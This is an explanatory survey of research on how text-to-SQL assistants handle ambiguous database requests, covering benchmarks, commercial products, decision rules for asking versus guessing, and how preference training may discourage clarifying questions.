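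The benefit of sampling is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that their five queries rarely contained both readings, because the tests differ. Liu and Erdelt's main sampling method explicitly asks for different queries, while Xu and colleagues made the same request five times. Liu and Erdelt's test is also less demanding. Two queries that differ in a join can prompt a useful question even if both contain mistakes elsewhere, whereas SpecBridge requires a correct query for each reading.

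It is less clear how either method would treat a request that is already specific. BIRD-Interact's tasks contain about five annotated ambiguities each, so there is nearly always something to ask. Sampling produced at least one question on almost every task, and the two methods together produced 12–17 questions per task before duplicates were removed. Liu and Erdelt say a real system would need to rank the questions and ask the user only the important ones.

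On tasks where the system could ask only a few questions, a list of flagged ambiguities raised the benchmark's combined success score from 13.0 to 20.4 for GLM-4.5-Air and from 17.9 to 24.6 for MiniMax-M2.5. Qwen3.5-122B improved by about two points, which could be chance. Adding the questions from sampling changed these scores by less than one point. Most of the additional ambiguities count as unimportant in the benchmark, and its checks often don't account for their effect on the result.

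Liu and Erdelt also tried the methods on AMBROSIA, where a system returns queries instead of asking. With a basic prompt, Qwen3.5-122B achieved full coverage on 2.5% of the 1,149 ambiguous questions. Flagging raised this to 7.2%, and both methods together to 13.4%. But precision fell from 45% to 21% as the average number of distinct queries rose from 2.0 to 6.9, so part of the gain came from returning more queries.

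The models in SpecBridge did better than that without a separate search for ambiguities. Using AMBROSIA's prompt, Xu and colleagues found that Sonnet 5.5 covered every reading for 26 of 90 ambiguous questions and GPT-6 Sol did so for 18. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but the newer models still miss at least one reading of most questions.

### What commercial assistants do

Companies add their own rules on top of the model, so a product may behave quite differently from the model inside it. The companies' documentation describes these rules but doesn't show how well they work. Xu and colleagues used documentation to imitate product behaviour in their experiments and didn't test the products themselves.

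Snowflake's Cortex Analyst is the most cautious of the three products described here. Its "classification agent" sorts incoming questions into categories, including "ambiguous". According to the API documentation, a response contains either SQL or a list of suggested questions, never both. In Snowflake's example, the assistant labels a question ambiguous and suggests asking which company had the most revenue or which placed the most orders.

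This rule excludes replies that give a query for each reading, which SpecBridge rewards. The assistant could still mention an open choice in the text alongside its SQL. According to a fuller version of the documentation, the assistant also supports conversations with follow-up questions, so a user who picks a suggestion no longer has to start over.

The classifier decides whether Cortex Analyst stops or answers. If the classifier relies mainly on the words of the question, Liu and Erdelt's results suggest that it would detect a vague word such as "best" more easily than an open choice about how to join tables. It might then classify a question about the tallest superhero as clear, and Cortex Analyst would return one of the two heroes. The documentation doesn't give the classifier's error rate.

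Databricks leaves more to the person who sets up its assistant, Genie. Databricks' *Curate an effective Genie Agent* recommends defining business terms in SQL where possible, which settles many ambiguities before anyone asks a question. To make Genie ask about the rest, the person setting it up writes an instruction that names the topic and the details a user must supply, requires Genie to ask for any that are missing, and includes an example question. One such instruction requires Genie to ask for the missing details before answering if a request for a breakdown of sales performance leaves out the time range, the sales channel or the measures of interest.

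An author can only write such a rule for an ambiguity they have foreseen. Most sales managers would think of the time range, but few would think of ties. Such a rule can also cause needless questions if a user always means the same sales channel.

Genie may not follow the instruction every time, either. On Databricks' community forum, the user michael365 reported that an instruction to resolve ambiguity before answering worked only sometimes. A Databricks employee replied that this can happen, especially when the behaviour is defined only in plain text. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but the reply fits Databricks' general preference for SQL definitions over written instructions.

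Microsoft's description of its Fabric data agent includes no step for asking the user about an ambiguous question. The agent chooses a data source, rephrases the question "for clarity and structure", generates a query, checks it and runs it. It checks that the query is well formed and complies with security and content policies, so a valid query based on a reading the user didn't intend would pass. An agent's authors can add definitions, rules and example queries, and could presumably use them to tell it when to ask. Without such instructions, the rephrasing step could replace an ambiguous question with a specific one, and the user would see only the answer.

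## Does a clarifying question lead to the right query?

A clarifying question helps only if the user ends up with the query they wanted. For the request for the average rental price per day, the assistant has to notice that the request is ambiguous and identify which part is unclear. Asking which price column to use would waste the user's time, because that part is already clear. The assistant also has to ask in terms the user understands. A shop manager can probably say whether longer rentals should count more in the average, but may not know what "the ratio of the averages" means. Finally, the assistant has to write a query that follows the reply and meets the rest of the request, such as giving the figures by age rating.

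A mistake at any step can produce a wrong number, and the assistant must repeat the steps for every open point. If a request had four open points and the assistant had an independent 80% chance of settling each one correctly, it would get all four right only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

### Noticing an ambiguity and locating it

*CLARITY* (Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that records the cause of each ambiguity. A program takes a question from Spider or BIRD, picks a column in its reference query and looks for other columns with similar names or meanings. A language model then invents a term that could refer to any of these columns and puts it into the question. One result is a request for the "date claim" of every claim whose amount is no higher than the average. The date could be when the customer made the claim or when the insurer settled it, and the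 amount could be the sum claimed or the sum settled.

Sarwar and colleagues used these questions to test AMBISQL, the tool with multiple-choice questions described earlier. The table gives the percentage of questions that it flagged as ambiguous, and the percentage for which it also identified the right source of the ambiguity in the schema:

| Questions | Flagged | Right source |
|---|---|---|
| Spider, one ambiguous column term | 99.6 | 57.8 |
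| Spider, two ambiguous column terms | 100.0 | 20.4 |
| BIRD, one ambiguous column term | 98.9 | 50.1 |
| BIRD, two ambiguous column terms | 100.0 | 5.4 |

The near-perfect flagging means little, because every question in the table is ambiguous. The last column is a better measure of whether the tool's question would help, though some of the tool's misses may be harmless. Sarwar and colleagues attribute part of the error to confusion between terms that share words with several columns and terms that share a meaning with them. That distinction wouldn't matter to a user choosing from the right list of columns. The lowest figure is also based on only 45 questions, which are all the BIRD questions of that kind in the benchmark.

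ABISS points to a similar weakness in eight open models with 7 to 122 billion parameters. Sullutrone and colleagues had each model assign a question to one of their categories of ambiguous and unanswerable questions and then talk to a simulated user, a language model that knows the intended reading. The models reliably noticed a problem but often chose the wrong category. The category matters because a model should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question but explain why it can't answer an unanswerable one.

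When Sullutrone and colleagues told the models the correct category, their queries and explanations improved a lot. The models still answered few of the ambiguous questions correctly, and often failed even after the user had given them useful information. The stronger models usually stopped asking once they had a relevant answer, while the weaker ones kept asking. For the stronger models, the remaining problem was mostly writing the final query.

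### How BIRD-Interact tests a whole conversation

BIRD-Interact, which Liu and Erdelt used to compare ways of finding ambiguities, scores the query at the end of the conversation. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIRD-INTERACT*, started from clear requests that each had a reference query, and trained annotators made them ambiguous:

| What the annotators change | Example |
|---|---|
| Make the wording vague | "elderly people" in place of an age limit |
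| Leave out a detail of the calculation | "all customers and their orders", without saying whether to include customers who have none |
| Remove a definition from the documentation | a score called AVS, which the request depends on |

Some databases also contain missing values or inconsistent formats, which add further uncertainty. The full benchmark has 600 tasks with an average of 3.9 ambiguities each. For every ambiguity, the annotators record the part of the reference query that resolves it, such as `WHERE age > 80` for "elderly people". They also check that nobody could solve the task without clarification and that an expert could solve it with the clarifications.

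The answer to one clarifying question can make another necessary. In a task about artifacts that need "urgent care", the user explains that the phrase means ranking them by AVS. The documentation defines the two quantities that go into AVS, but the annotators removed the definition of AVS itself, so the system has to ask again.

The simulated user answers in two steps. A language model first decides whether the system's question is about a recorded ambiguity, about another detail answerable from the reference query, or improper, such as a request for the answer. It then writes a reply from the relevant piece of SQL, or refuses.

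Huo and colleagues limit how much a system can ask and tell it how much of its budget remains. In the conversation mode, the system can ask one question per turn, and the number of turns is the number of ambiguities plus three. If its query fails, it can revise it once. In the agent mode, the system can also explore the database, and every action has a cost. For a task with *m* ambiguities, the budget is

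$$B = 6 + 2m + 2 \times 3.$$

Asking a question uses 2 units, submitting a query to the user uses 3, running a query uses 1, and looking something up uses 0.5 or 1. The system has 20 units when there are four ambiguities. Asking about all four uses 8 and leaves 12 for exploring and submitting.

If the system gets the first query right, the user makes a follow-up request. If it never does, the task ends. For example, after asking the system to create a table of employees who earn more than $100,000, the user might ask for only the engineers in it. The system then has to keep track of the conversation and work with a database that its own query has changed.

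These are the percentages of the 600 tasks that five of the seven tested models solved:

| Model | Conversation: first request | Conversation: both requests | Agent: first request | Agent: both requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 8.7 | 29.2 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3 | 14.2 | 27.8 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 10.3 |
| o3-mini | 24.0 | 15.8 | 19.8 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 22.0 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 4.2 |

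All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. Liu and Erdelt reported low scores for two newer open models as well, but neither is among today's strongest.

Most attempts failed on the ambiguous first request. As an agent, GPT-5 solved the first request in 29.2% of tasks and both the first request and the follow-up in 17.0%, so it solved about 58% of the follow-ups it reached. By the same calculation, the seven models solved between 28% and 66% of the follow-ups they reached. Each did better on those than on first requests, though the tasks that got that far were probably easier than average. Huo and colleagues conclude that follow-ups are harder than first requests, but the table doesn't support this, because its figures for solving both requests also count the tasks that ended before the follow-up.

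The averages also combine kinds of task with very different success rates. As an agent, GPT-5 solved 58.4% of the first requests that involved managing data, such as creating or updating a table, but only 15.6% of the analytical ones, such as asking for a number from the database.

### Why most of the conversations fail

Huo and colleagues examined 50 failures and attributed more than 80% to ambiguities the system hadn't fully resolved. In many cases it asked too few questions, asked none, or asked about the wrong thing. Systems asked for clarification only about once per task on average, although a task has about four ambiguities.

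Huo and colleagues also tested GPT-5's query writing separately from its questioning. They gave it the clarification dialogues that o3-mini and Qwen3-Coder had held with the simulated user, and GPT-5 wrote only the final SQL query. It succeeded significantly more often than when it asked its own questions, so it could use the needed information but hadn't obtained it by asking. In ABISS, by contrast, models often failed even with useful replies. Both results could be right, because ABISS tested open models, some of them small.

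Asking for more help isn't enough. As an agent, o3-mini used 36% of its budget on asking the user questions and 55% on submitting queries to the user. It ran very few queries of its own and solved fewer than a fifth of the first requests. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the two best agents, explored the database and questioned the user early on, then tested and submitted queries.

Gaps in the middle of a chain of definitions were especially hard to spot. In the AVS task, the system can read the definitions of the two underlying quantities, so it may not detect that the definition linking them to the request is missing. In the conversation mode, every model tested did worse on such gaps than on simple missing definitions.

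The low success rates also reflect difficult SQL. The reference queries average 252 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 50 in the original BIRD benchmark, so many tasks would be hard even without ambiguity.

Some sensible questions can't improve the score either. Before comparing the results of analytical queries, the standard check removes rounding and the keyword `DISTINCT`, which drops duplicates. Annotators still count rounding as an ambiguity when the reference query rounds. A system that asks how many decimal places the user wants therefore uses a turn without improving its chance of passing, even if a real user would have appreciated the question.

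### Using the reply without losing the rest

Users' replies vary in how much they help. In the insurance example, the assistant asks which date and which amount the user means, and the user types only "made and settled", so the assistant has to work out that "made" refers to the date and "settled" to the amount. Sarwar and colleagues wrote complete conversations that included such replies and had five models produce the final query, so the models didn't need to come up with the clarifying question.

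On Spider, the models were right in 79–82% of conversations with a detailed reply, 75–79% of those with a partial one like "made and settled", and 63–76% of those with an unhelpful one like "I don't know". In the benchmark's example of an unhelpful reply, the correct ending is to say that no query is possible, so the last score probably measures whether a model will stop instead of writing a query. Scores for short, direct replies ranged from 42% to 73%, but they seem to also include unanswerable questions, so they don't show that users should avoid short answers.

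A second ambiguous term barely lowered accuracy in these conversations. When the ambiguous terms shared words with several columns, accuracy was 73–78% with one term and 72–77% with two. AMBISQL's ability to identify the source of the ambiguity fell much more steeply with a second term. Multiple ambiguities therefore seem harder to find than to resolve.

An assistant also has to decide how to combine the user's reply with the original request. Many systems have a language model rewrite the two as a new, self-contained question. According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst does this with follow-ups, and so does a component of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. The alternative is to add the user's choice to the end of the unchanged request. For the film request, the addition would be "Divide the average price by the average duration."

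Xu and colleagues compared these approaches on 363 readings drawn at random from SpecBridge, using the same four models as before:

| Text given to the model | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| Open request, unchanged, plus one clause stating the choice | 80.7% |
| Open request, rewritten by the model to express the chosen reading | 72.2% |
| Request and choice, condensed by the model into a new question | 70.2% |

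The added clause worked about as well as a request that was specific from the start. The two kinds of rewriting lowered the share of correct queries by 8.5 and 10.5 points, and the drop was largest for the smaller models, Haiku and Luna.

When a model answered the original specific request correctly but failed on the rewritten one, the user's choice was missing in only 12% of cases. Most often, the rewrite had lost a formula, an output column or a join between tables. The film request, for example, also asks for the average replacement cost and a comparison with the average across ratings. A rewrite could get the daily price right but leave out the comparison. The user would see that the assistant had followed their answer and might not check the rest.

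The same thing happened with 85 questions from BIRD. A simulated user added one sentence to resolve the ambiguity, such as an instruction to return all tied rows. Sonnet and Sol were right in 58.2% of cases when they received the question with that sentence added, and in 47.6% with a condensed version. The difference was largest when the ambiguity was about ties.

Xu and colleagues added the comparison with the unchanged request after seeing half the results, so the advantage could be somewhat overstated. The BIRD results make it unlikely that the effect is an accident of the first test.

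The clauses in the experiment also state the intended reading precisely, whereas a real user might reply "the second one". If the assistant offered the readings, it can supply the exact wording of the one the user picked. A vague typed reply such as "the normal average" would not settle which reading the user meant, however the assistant stored it.

Adding text also works poorly for some follow-ups. If a user asks for the sales of Product A and then types "What about Product B?", the assistant has to replace part of the request. Adding clauses seems best for settling a choice within a request, but the assistant may need to rewrite a request that has changed. Each SpecBridge request has only one open choice, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method still works after four replies.

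### Are simulated users like real ones?

Nearly all of these results depend on a language model playing the user. One danger is that it gives away the answer. Huo and colleagues tested this with a set of 2,100 questions, some of which improperly asked for the reference query or for step-by-step help. They compared their two-step simulated user with one that replies from a single prompt. The table shows how often each mishandled the improper questions:

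| Model playing the user | Single prompt | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.7% | 12.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.4% | 4.6% |

A benchmark with the simpler kind of user could reward a system for extracting the answer instead of asking good questions. The two-step version greatly reduces this risk, but with Gemini 2.0 Flash it still failed on about one in eight improper questions.

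Simulated users can also know too much. The one in BIRD-Interact has the reference query, so it can answer a question about any detail of the SQL. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that real users may start with only a vague goal, but chose this design to make the evaluation reliable. Their example of a good question is whether an "interference score" for telescopes should use columns such as atmospheric interference or "RFI status". An astronomer could probably answer that, but someone preparing a budget report might not be able to, and the benchmark would treat the question as equally useful in both cases. The benchmark therefore hardly tests whether assistants ask questions that their users can answer.

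SpecBridge's simulated user always recognises the intended reading, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation. A real person shown both ways of averaging film prices might not know which one they need, or might pick the wrong one because its description sounds more familiar. CLARITY's partial and unhelpful replies are closer to how such a person might answer, but a language model wrote them too, and they don't include confident wrong answers.

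Huo and colleagues also had human experts work with the seven models on 100 tasks, and compared the models' success rates with those they achieved with simulated users. When GPT-4o played the user, the correlation was 0.84 for the two-step version and 0.61 for the single prompt. Models that do well with the two-step user therefore tend to do well with experts. But each correlation is based on only seven models, so the difference between 0.84 and 0.61 could be chance. The experts also had more database experience than the people who most need text-to-SQL. And a high correlation only shows that the models rank similarly. It would be just as high if every model solved 10 percentage points fewer tasks with people than with the simulated user.

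## When is asking better than guessing or showing several answers?

A clarifying question takes the user's time whether or not the reply changes anything, so it is worth asking only if it prevents enough wrong answers to make up for that time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats this as a value-of-information problem, in which someone must decide whether to spend time or effort reducing their uncertainty before acting. It traces the problem to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

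### A rule for one open choice

Suppose a request leaves one choice open and the assistant favours one of the readings. Five quantities determine whether it should ask:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | chance that the user means the favoured reading |
| *a* | chance that the query is correct if the assistant has the right reading |
| *r* | chance that the query is correct after the user replies to a question |
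| *L* | loss from a wrong answer that the user doesn't notice |
| *c* | cost to the user of reading and answering the question |

A silent guess succeeds only if both the reading and the query are right, which has probability *pa*, so its expected cost is (1 − *pa*)*L*. Asking always costs *c*, and the final answer is still wrong with probability 1 − *r*, so the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *r*)*L*. Asking is therefore cheaper when

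$$(r - pa)L > c.$$

The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements. They treat an unnoticed wrong answer as ten times as bad as having to answer a question.

| Case | Cost of guessing | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.6, *a* = *r* = 0.9, *L* = 10, *c* = 1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| The same, but *p* = 0.95 | 1.45 | 2.0 |
| The same as the first, but *r* = 0.5 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

In the first case, a guess is right 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.9), so asking is clearly better. Asking isn't worthwhile if the assistant is already nearly sure what the user means or handles replies badly.

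When *a* and *r* are equal, the condition simplifies to *a*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*. Asking helps only when the favoured reading is wrong and the assistant can write the query for the right one. With the other numbers from the first case, the break-even point is *p* ≈ 0.89.

Real values of *a* and *r* can be much lower than 0.9. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARCS*, wrote a benchmark of ambiguous questions about six existing databases and listed every reading they found valid, which took about two and a half hours per question. When they told the open model gpt-oss-120b which reading the user meant, its query was correct 52% of the time. When it had to resolve the ambiguities itself and could ask a simulated user, it succeeded 26% of the time. If *a* and *r* were both 0.52 in the first case above, asking would still win, by 5.8 to 6.9, but nearly half the answers would be wrong even after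 the user's reply.

*p* is probably the hardest quantity to estimate. An assistant could write several queries and count how many take each reading, but SpecBridge's sampling test showed that models mostly repeat one reading. If all five queries for the tallest superhero return a single row, the assistant would put *p* at 1 and guess, expecting a cost of 1. If half of users want ties included, the average cost is really 5.5.

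The burden of asking, *c*, also varies. Someone mid-conversation may not mind a question, while someone who has left a long analysis running may return to find that it stopped an hour ago to ask one. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites earlier research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task.

The rule assumes that the user never notices a wrong guess. If the assistant states its assumption, the user may notice the mistake and correct it. Let *d* be the chance that the user does so, and suppose a correction costs the same as answering a question. In the first case above, the expected cost is then 4.6 − 3.2*d*, ignoring the time to read the extra sentence. Stating the assumption therefore beats asking if the user catches more than about 81% of the wrong readings.

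In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues built an assistant that lists what the user might mean, weights each possibility, and simulates the user's replies to candidate questions. It asks only if the expected net benefit is greater than that of acting immediately. When the simulated user could easily correct an answer, the assistant often calculated that asking had no advantage over answering and waiting for a correction.

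### How many answers can a user read?

The assistant could also show an answer for every interpretation of the question. If the user recognises the one they meant, the expected loss is *s* + (1 − *a*)*L*, where *s* is the loss from having to read the extra answers. With *s* = 0.5 and the earlier numbers, showing both averages of the film prices has an expected loss of 1.5, which is lower than the expected loss from asking.

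This advantage disappears as open choices accumulate. Suppose each choice has two readings, the favoured one is right 60% of the time, and each extra answer costs 0.5 to read. The costs, again illustrative, are:

| Open choices | Guess | Show every answer | Ask about each choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 5.0 |

Asking takes the least effort once there are three choices, because the user would otherwise have eight answers to read. The figures in the last column are somewhat optimistic because they depend on the assistant using four replies as reliably as one.

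Better presentation can make several answers easier to read. For example, an assistant can put gross and net revenue in adjacent columns of one table. Hu and colleagues count such an answer as correct and as requiring no effort from the user.

For requests with several open choices, one proposed interface is a panel with a multiple-choice question for each. The user selects an answer to each question and immediately sees the query and its result, and can then change an answer to compare. A vague phrase such as "high transaction amount" has no finite list of readings, so the panel has a slider for the threshold instead. Users can also reject a question if the point was already clear. The panel still relies on the assistant to find the ambiguities, which remains difficult. On the accompanying benchmark, GPT-6 Sol got 51% of the final queries right, and no open model got more than 27%.

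### Which question should come first?

If several parts of a request are ambiguous and the assistant can ask only one question at a time, it needs a way to choose which question to ask. Qiu and colleagues use *expected information gain*, the amount by which a reply is expected to reduce uncertainty about the intended query.

They measure uncertainty by *entropy*. If candidate query *i* has probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the entropy is

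$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The entropy over possible queries is zero if one query is certain and one bit if two are equally likely. The gain from a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the reply.

In one version of their example about employees who joined after 2020 in sales, the system has four candidates:

| Candidate | Joined after | Department | Columns returned | Probability |
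|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 January 2020 | Sales | All | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 January 2020 | Sales | ID and name | 0.2 |
| 3 | 31 December 2020 | Sales | All | 0.2 |
| 4 | 31 December 2020 | Sales or marketing | ID and name | 0.2 |

The entropy is 1.922 bits. If the system asks about the department, there is an 80% chance that the user says "only sales". That leaves the first three candidates, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. Otherwise only the fourth is left and the entropy is zero. The average entropy after the reply is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 bits, so the question reduces the entropy by 0.722 bits on average. A question about the date splits the candidates 60–40 and reduces it by an average of 0.971 bits, so it is the better question. The system then discards the candidates that contradict the reply, rescales the probabilities and repeats the process until one query is likely enough.

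A question about which columns to return gains the same 0.971 bits as the question about the date, even though the date changes who is on the list and an extra column does little harm. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to information gain because it ignores both the burden of asking a question and the effect of the reply on the outcome.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 290 questions from Spider for which the model gave its most likely query a probability below 0.7. Choosing clarifying questions by expected information gain led to a correct result in 76.6% of cases, compared with 73.4% for a version that treated all replies as equally likely and 70.1% for choosing at random. The lead over the second-best method is about nine of the 290 questions. The model's confidence can also be low because the SQL is hard, so this is only partly a test of ambiguity.

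On AmbiQT's questions with two matching columns, the method got 59% right, compared with 49% for the best system that didn't ask. A system that has to guess between two equally good columns should get about half right, even with perfect SQL. The simulated user's replies came from the benchmark's own annotations, so the 59% score means the method often got the answer wrong even after a correct reply. On the harder Spider 2.0 benchmark, adding the method raised the scores of four existing systems by about three percentage points each. Qiu and colleagues say their method needs fewer questions than the alternatives, but their results tables report only accuracy.

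### Does the choice change the answer?

Some ambiguities don't affect the result, and an assistant can discover this by running the query for each interpretation. In *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026), a user asks for total revenue from a table with three completed orders, worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order with no recorded amount. SQL skips missing values when adding, so the total is $100 whether or not the query includes pending orders.

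If a pending order's missing amount is filled in as $50, the total is $150 with pending orders and $100 without them, so it matters whether they count. If the amount is zero, the total is $100 either way. It also helps to ask whether pending orders count before asking for the missing amount, because nobody needs to look it up if the user wants only completed orders.

AskWise runs the candidate queries on possible corrected versions of the data. It asks about a choice only after finding two runs that differ in that choice alone and give different results. It stops once every remaining combination gives the same answer, even if some choices are still open.

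Liang and colleagues tested AskWise on 120 generated sales tasks. Each task involved one choice of meaning and three decisions about duplicate records, which made 16 possible combinations per task. Returning the first result without asking gave a wrong answer in 580 of 1,920 simulated conversations. Asking about all four points always led to the right answer, but 79% of the questions were irrelevant. The version of AskWise that asks as soon as it finds a difference was also always right, and it averaged 0.84 questions and 13.2 query runs.

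AskWise therefore asks fewer questions but runs more queries. Asking about everything takes four questions and one query run. On these figures, AskWise is the better choice only if avoiding one question justifies almost four extra query runs. It probably does for a small sales table, but it may not for a query that takes ten minutes on a company's full records.

Two readings of a question can also give identical results today but different results once the data changes. Liang and colleagues swapped two values in one column of AmbiQT's databases and reran both reference queries. In 424 of 1,206 cases, the queries had agreed before the swap and differed afterwards. The method in *Probing Ambiguity* drops readings that give identical results on the current data, so it would miss these cases, which matters if the user will run the query again.

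AskWise also assumes that the intended query is among its candidates. When two models proposed queries for 155 AmbiQT questions, the initial candidates missed about 30% of the expected results. AskWise also checks only whether results differ, not by how much, so it might ask about a difference too small to matter. In that case, *L* in the decision rule is tiny and the assistant should answer.

### Answering before asking

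Xu and colleagues suggest using the extra computation to answer the user directly. In the first call of their method, *Decide-Then-Answer*, the model writes out each reading of the request as a complete request. If there is only one, the model answers it in a second call. If there are several, it answers up to four, each in a separate call. A program runs the resulting queries, drops any that fail and merges identical results. The user sees the first answer, with the others as alternatives.

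Across tests with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, Decide-Then-Answer returned every reading for 69 of 180 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions and 140 of 222 open requests from SpecBridge. Systems that return one answer did so for 17 and 0, though this comparison is rather generous to Decide-Then-Answer because those systems don't try to show alternatives. A single prompt that asked for all the readings returned them all for 44 and 111. Decide-Then-Answer was also more precise than that prompt on clear requests.

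Xu and colleagues then compared it with asking. A simulated user had one reading in mind and, if the first response didn't answer it, stated it in one more turn. The table shows the advantage of Decide-Then-Answer per 100 requests:

| Advantage of Decide-Then-Answer | AMBROSIA | SpecBridge |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer user turns than asking | 35.0 | 40.8 |
| Fewer user turns than giving one answer | 14.9 | 22.1 |
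| More correct final answers than asking | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| More correct final answers than giving one answer | 12.6 | 6.1 |

The gain in accuracy comes from requests where the right answer appears immediately, because the model doesn't have to write another query that could go wrong. The method needed 1.1 to 1.5 more model calls per request.

Only 20 of every 100 AMBROSIA requests in this comparison were ambiguous, and asking adds at most one turn per request. At least 15 of the 35 saved turns must therefore come from clear requests where the assistant asked unnecessarily. Decide-Then-Answer also mistakes those requests for ambiguous ones, but this does less harm because the user usually still gets the right answer, along with an unnecessary alternative. With a better test for ambiguity, asking would add fewer unnecessary turns.

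The simulated user always recognises the intended reading, which favours showing alternatives. The imitated product behaviour is based only on documentation. Xu and colleagues also count turns but not reading time, and each SpecBridge request has only one open choice, the case where showing both readings is easiest.

### When the assistant should still ask

Decide-Then-Answer's limit of four readings is too low for a request such as "List recent courses", because "recent" could mean any cutoff date. Asking for the date is quicker than showing four guesses. Asking also makes sense when each query is slow or expensive, because one reply from the user can avoid running several queries.

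The case for asking is strongest when the assistant changes data. If a user tells it to delete inactive customers, it can't carry out two readings of the request and let the user pick one afterward. It could show which rows each reading would delete, but it would still need a reply before acting. The loss *L* is also much larger if nobody can restore the data. With *p* = 0.95 and *a* = *r* = 0.9, asking becomes worthwhile once *L* exceeds about 22 times the burden of asking, and the loss of customer records could easily exceed that.

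Asking can also be worthwhile when the reply applies to later requests. Hu and colleagues treat rounding and ties as conventions that a user could set once, instead of ambiguities in each request. In the earlier example with *p* = 0.95 and *L* = 10, asking reduces the expected loss by only 0.45 per request, which is less than the penalty for asking. If the assistant remembers the reply and it applies to later requests, the total reduction exceeds that penalty by the third request.

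### The cost of asking too much

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily produce better results. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their assistant on household tasks in which users have preferences that they don't mention. It satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions asked about five times as many but satisfied 44%. Their assistant also did about six points better than a version that always asked. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weighed the benefit of a question against the user's effort in four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. Their method matched or beat their best hand-tuned thresholds.

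Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, introduce a benchmark that scores both mistakes and excess questions. A model talks to a simulated user about an ambiguous factual question or product search, with at most five clarifying questions. Identifying the right meaning earns one point. The benchmark then subtracts a cost for the text the model writes, along with penalties for unhelpful questions and similar failures. *Regret* is how far the resulting score falls short of that of a reference strategy. These are some of the results on factual questions:

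| Model | Right meaning | Average turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 |
| K2-V2 | 39% | 0.0 | 0.27 |
| K2Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 |

K2-V2 almost never asked and usually got the meaning wrong. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were about equally successful, but Scout took nearly twice as many turns, so its score was lower. Much of K2Think V2's extreme score comes from long messages rather than from asking too often. It took about 3.4 times as many turns as GPT-4.1, but its text cost was 40 times as high.

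The size of such gaps depends on the weights in the score. Ta and colleagues, who didn't test database requests, acknowledge that extra confirmation may be worthwhile when the stakes are high. Likewise, a larger *L* in the decision rule justifies more questions.

The benefit of asking also depends on how clearly the user answers. When Ta and colleagues made the simulated user vague, Qwen 3.5 Flash took 2.0 turns instead of 1.1 and identified the right meaning 67% of the time instead of 71%. An assistant that gets a vague reply should therefore lower its estimate of *r* before asking again. It may do better to show the remaining answers, since a user who can't describe a calculation might still recognise the number they need.

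## Does preference training discourage clarifying questions?

Clarifying questions are often worth the user's time, but *Let Me Clarify* (2026) says models still rarely ask them in practice, despite several methods for teaching the behaviour. One popular explanation is that preference training teaches models to answer instead.

In preference training, raters see the conversation so far and candidates for the assistant's next reply, but nothing after it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that this makes a clarifying question hard to judge, because its benefit appears only after the user replies. They speculate that raters therefore favour complete answers, even ones that assume one interpretation of an ambiguous request.

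Suppose a rater compares two replies to a request for the average rental price per day. One gives $2.00, the average of the films' daily prices, and the other asks whether longer rentals should weigh more. If the rater wanted the average of daily prices, the first reply is complete and correct and the second only delays the same answer, so the rater reasonably chooses the first. A rater who wanted the weighted average, $1.50, has a reason to choose the question, but only if they realise that $2.00 comes from a different calculation. They probably won't if the reply gives just the number. Both raters then choose the answer, and training on their choices makes the model more likely to guess.

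Developers still collect ratings this way. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of preference data, includes conversations of several turns, but its annotators judged only the last reply. Three to five people rated each pair of replies, and the overall preference is the rounded average of the three scores that agree most. If three of five raters interpret a question the way the assistant guessed, the other two may have no effect on the label. For programming requests, the annotators also considered whether the code had enough comments and followed established style, which gives them little reason to favour a reply without code, such as a clarifying question. Time pressure could add to the problem, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that hurried raters may judge by superficial features.

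*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements between raters in two preference datasets and found that 20% in one and 22% in the other involved a prompt that left the task unclear. In one example, the user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt for the user's input.

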